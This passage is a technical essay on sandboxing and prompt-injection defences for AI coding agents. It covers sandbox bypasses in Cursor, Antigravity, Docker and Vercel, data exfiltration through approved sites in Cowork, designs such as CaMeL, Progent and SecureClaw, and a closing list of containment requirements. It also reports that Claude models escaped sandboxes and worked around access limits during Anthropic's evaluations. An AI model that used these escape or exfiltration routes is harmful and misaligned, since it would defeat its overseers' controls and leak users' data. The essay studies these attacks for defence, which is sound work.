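INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) gives the flaw in Cursor's handling of settings files a severity of 8.5. A settings file in a project could contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points, and Cursor ran them when the agent finished its turn. A stranger could put such a file in the project beforehand, or an injected instruction could make the agent create one.

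The Git finding shows how a sandbox can repeat the mistakes of a text filter. Cursor's rules protected Git settings by their path, but Git can keep the same settings in a folder with another name. Although the kernel enforced the rules correctly, they didn't cover that folder. Antigravity's sandbox had a broader version of this problem. Its Seatbelt profile permitted everything by default, so Google's developers would have had to anticipate every dangerous feature of macOS.

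The agent could exploit the Docker flaw directly, without relying on another program to find a file it had altered. Docker runs a background service that has wide access to the computer and that other programs can use to start containers. If the agent can reach this service, it can open a folder through Docker even when the sandbox blocks access to that folder. Blocking the connection to Docker solves the problem but also stops the agent from doing legitimate work with containers.

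Pillar recommends sandboxes that deny access by default, approval before an agent changes a file that can start a program, and the same restrictions on helper programs as on the agent. These measures are sensible, but programmers often ask agents to edit build scripts and editor settings, so stricter protection would probably bring back some of the prompts that the sandbox removed. Pillar sells software that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of risk.

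The agent can also be the program that later trusts a file. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can get into an agent's saved memory or standing instructions, which the agent loads each time it starts. A sandbox that lets the agent write to those files doesn't prevent this, even if its limits on other files work perfectly.

### The dispute over the Antigravity findings

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as security vulnerabilities. It lowered their severity ratings because an attacker would need to persuade a developer to trust a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either vulnerability. The other products received fixes, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the Codex finding, which it rated as high severity.

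The disagreement was therefore about how serious the flaws were and whether they needed a fix. Pillar responded, according to The Next Web, that developers open unfamiliar projects every day. Google is right that an attack needs more than one step, and it may be harder to carry out than an attack on an exposed server. But the main reason to sandbox a coding agent is that it may follow hostile instructions in the material it reads. A sandbox that works only when the project is trustworthy gives little protection when users most need it.

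### Data that leaves through approved sites

A network proxy can stop an agent from contacting an unknown site, but it is much less useful when an attacker can receive data through an approved one. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so the proxy allowed them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

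Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the current session's token, so an attacker's key hidden in a document no longer works. The proxy has to be on the user's side because a request with the attacker's key looks like any other customer's request to the servers.

Anthropic now treats approving a site as permitting everything the agent can do there. This is a better approach because a site that seems safe for downloading software may also let anyone upload a file or post a message, and a filter that checks only the site's name can't allow downloads while blocking uploads and posts.

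The cloud version of Claude Code uses a more precise check for Git. The user's real Git credentials never enter the sandbox. When the agent tries to publish a change, a proxy checks the agent's limited credential and confirms that the change is going to the permitted branch. The proxy adds the credential that the code-sharing site needs only after both checks pass. This works well because Git has few operations, and the proxy can recognize them. A general proxy for websites would need similar rules for every site on its list.

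Even careful filtering can miss a transfer that another server makes. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw that the security startup AIR found in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The researchers sent an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that normally proves a computer's identity. While handling it, the server contacted a computer the researchers controlled and passed on data. The sandbox's network filter did not detect this transfer because the sandbox had communicated only with the approved server.

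Vercel had no fix when Smalley reported the flaw on 13 October 2026. It had told AIR that it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to repair it. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but couldn't rule it out. Until there is a fix, the most dependable protection is to keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox, where the agent could leak them. Controlling which data may go to which tool could also help, because it can block sensitive data even when the destination is approved.

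### How sandboxes meet Anderson's requirements

Anderson's 1972 report required a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. An operating-system sandbox comes much closer to meeting these requirements than a filter on command text does, but how close depends on which parts of the product the sandbox covers.

For a program inside the sandbox, the kernel checks each attempt to open a file, including attempts made long after the command started. These checks don't cover what the harness or the code editor does for the agent outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one case, Claude Code read a settings file during start-up and ran the hook it contained. A sandbox for shell commands would not have been in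 use at that point. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code ignore project settings until the user had agreed to trust the folder.

A sandbox is harder for an agent to tamper with than a filter whose rules sit in an ordinary project file, because the kernel enforces the sandbox's limits while a command runs. But the agent may still be able to change something that determines how the next command or session starts. Settings that only an administrator can edit help prevent this, as does keeping the sandbox's configuration outside every folder the agent can write to.

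Verification is the weakest point. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the operating system that Anderson already considered too large to check. The rules can also be long; the Seatbelt profile for Claude Code fills about 20 pages of Plaskett's appendix. A virtual machine leaves less for an outsider to trust, because a program inside it has fewer ways to communicate with the host, but shared folders and background services restore some of those ways.

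Anthropic has published the code of its sandbox runtime, and Codex is also open source, so outsiders can at least inspect how these products apply the kernel's limits. Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandbox products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but he praises Anthropic's account of its designs as an exception. Such accounts let users find out what a sandbox was never meant to cover, though they don't prove that it works.

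A sandbox can also fail because somebody configured it incorrectly. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and in August 2026 its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a search for such behaviour in recent internal evaluations. Where those evaluations used its sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems. It found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

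Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) found that Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around access limits on real systems, with minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

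## 2025 and 2026: designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

A sandbox can keep an agent out of a folder or away from an unknown website, but the agent can still misuse the tools and accounts that users give it for legitimate work. An assistant with permission to send email can send a private document to the wrong person. An agent with a login for a code-sharing site can publish a secret file there. Both actions can stay within the sandbox's limits on files and network addresses. In the Cowork case, Claude uploaded a user's files to a stranger's account over a connection that the proxy allowed for legitimate reasons.

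In 2025 and 2026, researchers published designs that assume the model will sometimes follow an injected instruction, and that limit what the model can do next. The strictest designs also prevent agents from doing a lot of useful work.

### The confused deputy

The standard name for this problem comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

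The compiler needed the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no access to the billing file could not have supplied one for that file.

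An agent that follows an injected instruction is also a confused deputy, because it carries out a stranger's request with the user's login. Checking the user's permissions doesn't help, since the user has them. The problem is harder to fix in an agent than in the compiler, because Tymshare's programmers could find the lines of code that handled the user's file, while a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in one prompt and may act on either.

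### Two rules of thumb

One approach is to avoid giving an agent every capability that an attack needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of them prevents this theft.

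An agent's ability to send data out is often the hardest to remove, because it can leak data by loading an image from a website or by showing the user a link to click. In a case Willison later highlighted, the firm PromptArmor showed that a poisoned integration guide on the web could get Google's Antigravity to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

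Willison's rule excludes an assistant that on its own reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies, which is roughly what many people want from an email assistant. The rule also covers only data theft, so an agent with no way to send data out could still delete a live database.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such damage. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

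| Permitted pair | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input and private data | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A person confirms bookings, and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources |
| Untrustworthy input and outside actions | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | The browser has no logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private data |
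| Private data and outside actions | A coding agent that changes a company's live systems | The agent reads only material from trusted authors |

An ordinary coding agent that works on a private project, reads web pages and runs commands doesn't fit any of these pairs. Meta would let it work only with supervision, such as human approval. Human approval is a weak fallback, because Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule suits background tasks poorly because nobody is there to approve actions.

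Changing the agent's powers partway through a session can make the rule less restrictive. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data. It permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injected instruction may still be in its prompt, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Both rules treat each power as all or nothing. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this.

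| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never receives their results | Affect the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for one document |
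| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

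Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at worst be counted as an invoice. It can't make the agent open other files or change the recipient.

The patterns suit agents with one well-defined job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, the agent never sees outside documentation. A second model reads the documentation and returns a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An injection would be unlikely to get through this format, but the agent would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

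Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions would keep the agent more useful. But a hijacked agent could write a harmful network request into the project's code instead of making the request itself, and the user might run that code later.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system based on the "code, then execute" pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how this Google DeepMind design handles a request:

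1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results as variables without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name or a date, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
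4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Someone else in the channel posts an instruction to forward all the user's files. This may fool the quarantined model, but the model has no tool for forwarding files and the plan has no such step. The model could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The fifth step guards against this kind of attack, because a policy can block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source.

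That policy also blocks the message when nobody is attacking, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. Someone has to decide whether the channel is trustworthy enough, or ask the user to confirm the address.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, banking and travel applications. The attacks are instructions in the data that the tools return. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on this benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). In the same study, an agent without a defence completed 70% of the tasks, and 31% of the attacks on it succeeded.

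These attacks were fixed, and results on fixed attacks are normally weak evidence about attackers who adapt. CaMeL's result is stronger evidence than a filter's would be, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, so rewording an attack can't add a step to the plan. An attacker would have to influence the agent through the values that the quarantined model returns.

The drop in completed tasks varies a lot between studies. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Its policies refused at least 17 of the others, though every request was legitimate. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

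Stronger models seem to lose less task success under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, with each agent running CaMeL (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They turned the policies off for these tests, so these drops don't include tasks that would have failed because a policy refused them.

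Most of the failures in that study happened because the planner had to settle on a plan too early. If a tool returned something unexpected, an ordinary agent could add a step, while CaMeL could follow only the branches already in its plan. This is a serious problem for programming, where the next step often depends on an error message that the planner could not have predicted.

### Gaps in CaMeL and its successors

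CaMeL fixes the possible steps of a plan, but false data can still influence which of them the interpreter takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering. Most browsing plans include a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so an agent can follow its plan and still click on an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

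The extended system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, because the planner had to cover many screens that might never appear.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "yes" and later changes it to "no" only if a secret number is low. If the number is high, the variable stays "yes", which reveals that the number is high, but CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret because no instruction changed it. CaMeL also retries failed plans, which can leak information because each refusal by a policy may reveal a little more.

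They responded with a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels forward, and proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. An agent built in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator included a summary of the applications in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached the third agent's planner, which added an email to an outsider.

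The fix passes instructions and data separately, with the labels attached, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the fix. The fix lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before running it. If some path through the plan would break a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. In a test with a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the test around rules that CaMeL can't express, so it illustrates what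 the extra check is for but is weak evidence of how often agents need it.

### Policy languages

An alternative design lets the agent read tool results and choose its next step as usual, but checks each tool call against a policy for the current task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

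A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. Ordinary software then checks logically whether the new policy allows anything that the old one refused. If the new policy doesn't, the software applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. If an instruction injected into an email leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending the inbox to a stranger, that rule can't take effect without approval.

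On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These tests approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results depended on the model writing sensible policies, not on the approval step. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so a user would have to answer far fewer prompts than if every command needed approval.

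*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that an attacker may be able to manipulate a model that updates them. The approval step limits the second problem, but a user can still approve a bad expansion. Progent also can't recognise harm within what a rule allows, so a rule that permits messages to Alice also permits false ones.

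Rules about arguments work well when a tool has separate fields for a recipient and a message. But a coding agent's shell tool has one field for the whole command, so a policy for it has the same weaknesses as the agent's command lists. Like Trail of Bits, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend narrower tools instead.

### Narrow credentials and staged actions

Limiting the agent's credentials reduces the damage from a mistake in any of these policies. A credential can be restricted to one repository or to reading without writing, and it can expire quickly so that a stolen copy soon stops working. Neither limit prevents misuse within the credential's scope during the session, but an agent with only read access to one repository can't delete another, whatever an injected instruction tells it to do.

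An agent that never holds the credential is safer still. In Claude Code's cloud version, a Git proxy adds the real credential only after checking the request. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that does something similar on a developer's own computer by keeping credentials out of the agent process's memory.

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw extends this to private data and to actions. When the agent fetches an invoice, it receives a reference number and a short summary, while the document stays in protected storage. The reference works only in the current session and expires. It resembles one of Hardy's capabilities, except that another component has to approve each use.

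To email the invoice, the agent submits a proposal. A policy engine approves the exact combination of recipient, document and other details, and a separate program sends the email only if nothing has changed since the approval. The agent can't use the same approval twice. If the proposal is refused, SecureClaw may suggest a safer alternative, such as saving a draft for the user.

Ma and Schmid compared their system with adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks:

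| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

The researchers had designed one of the three systems, and adapting the other two may have affected the results. The overall pattern is still plausible. Systems that let the agent react to what it finds complete more tasks, but a few more attacks succeed. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits the authority that agents delegate to one another, reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points on the same benchmark.

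SecureClaw can protect private data only if it recognises that the data is private. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of the protected fields in another benchmark, private values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked cases. The summaries can also reveal secrets, because they have to give the agent some information to plan with.

Staging helps most with actions that can't be undone. An agent can save a draft instead of sending an email, or propose a code change on a separate branch instead of releasing it. Someone still has to review the result, but one review of a finished change may replace dozens of approval prompts. A backup or snapshot can make deletion reversible too, as long as the agent can't delete the backup.

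### An example: public bug reports and a private repository

Suppose a company keeps its source code in a private repository and lets anyone report bugs on a public page. A programmer asks an agent to fix this week's bugs and reply to the people who reported them. One report contains a hidden instruction to include some of the private code in the reply.

Willison describes a similar real flaw involving GitHub's official tool server, which let an agent read public reports, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes that others may be able to see). An attacker could put instructions in a public report to make the agent copy data from a private repository into a pull request.

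A denylist wouldn't stop the leak, because replying to reports is part of the agent's job. A sandbox probably wouldn't either, since the agent needs to contact the code-sharing site. Data-flow rules like CaMeL's label the private code as readable only by the company's staff. Anyone can read a public reply, so a policy blocks any reply that contains the code, whatever led the agent to write it. A standard thank-you message doesn't carry that label, so the policy allows it.

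Fixing the bugs is harder. Any fix depends on what the report said, so the fix is labeled "untrusted" too, and a policy that kept all untrusted data out of the repository would block it. The company could instead let the agent write to a separate branch and have a programmer review the change before it is merged into the main code. A quarantined model could also reduce each report to a few fixed fields, such as the affected feature and the version number. This would remove most injected instructions, but it would also remove the description of how to reproduce the bug.

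| Protection | Prevents | Still permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Listed commands in a form the filter recognises, such as a common mistaken deletion | The leak, and any unlisted command | Upkeep, and some refusals of harmless commands |
| Sandbox | Changes outside the project and contact with unapproved sites | The leak through the approved site, and harmful changes inside the project | Requests for exceptions |
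| Data-flow rules | Private code in a public reply, and steps that the plan didn't include | A harmful fix based on a false report, if the reviewer misses it | Labels and policies to write, and fewer completed tasks |

Separate credentials would add protection in case a label is wrong. The process that posts replies needs access only to the public page, and the one that edits code needs only one private branch. With access limited this way, neither can publish the code by itself. The two processes still have to exchange some information, and if they pass it as free text, the text can include an instruction, as it did between the three CaMeL agents.

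The company would still need the sandbox, because the agent has to run the project's tests and CaMeL's labels don't follow data inside the programs that a test starts.

### Requirements for containment

Each of these requirements for an agent that runs commands responds to a published failure or test result:

1. Enforce limits on what a command does, whatever its wording. Most of the denylists that Chen and Lin tested missed at least one program for any file operation they tried to block.
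2. Resolve file and program names fully before comparing them. AutoGPT ran a forbidden program when the agent spelled its path differently.
3. Stop the agent from changing its own limits or any file that a trusted program will run. Auto-GPT's container and Cursor's sandbox both failed because the agent could change such files.
4. Apply the limits before loading anything from the project. Claude Code once ran a project's hook before the user had agreed to trust the folder.
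5. Refuse an action when the check can't decide and nobody is there to ask. Continue's automatic mode ran commands that its own check had marked for approval.
6. Show the user exactly what will run. A website could make Auto-GPT display misleading messages beside its requests for approval.
7. Keep valuable credentials out of the agent's reach. In Anthropic's test with a misleading prompt, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address.
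8. Check what data leaves and whose account receives it, as well as which site it goes to. Cowork's proxy approved an upload to the attacker's account because it checked only the site.
9. Don't let one agent read strangers' text, open private data and publish without a check in between. The flaw involving GitHub's tool server depended on that combination.
10. Keep data separate from instructions when agents pass work to each other. An injected instruction got through three agents that each had CaMeL's protection.
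11. Keep a copy of the project where the agent can't change it. A Cursor user complained that the agent could delete project files from inside a sandbox.
12. Test the design against attackers who know how it works and can adapt. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had done well on fixed tests.
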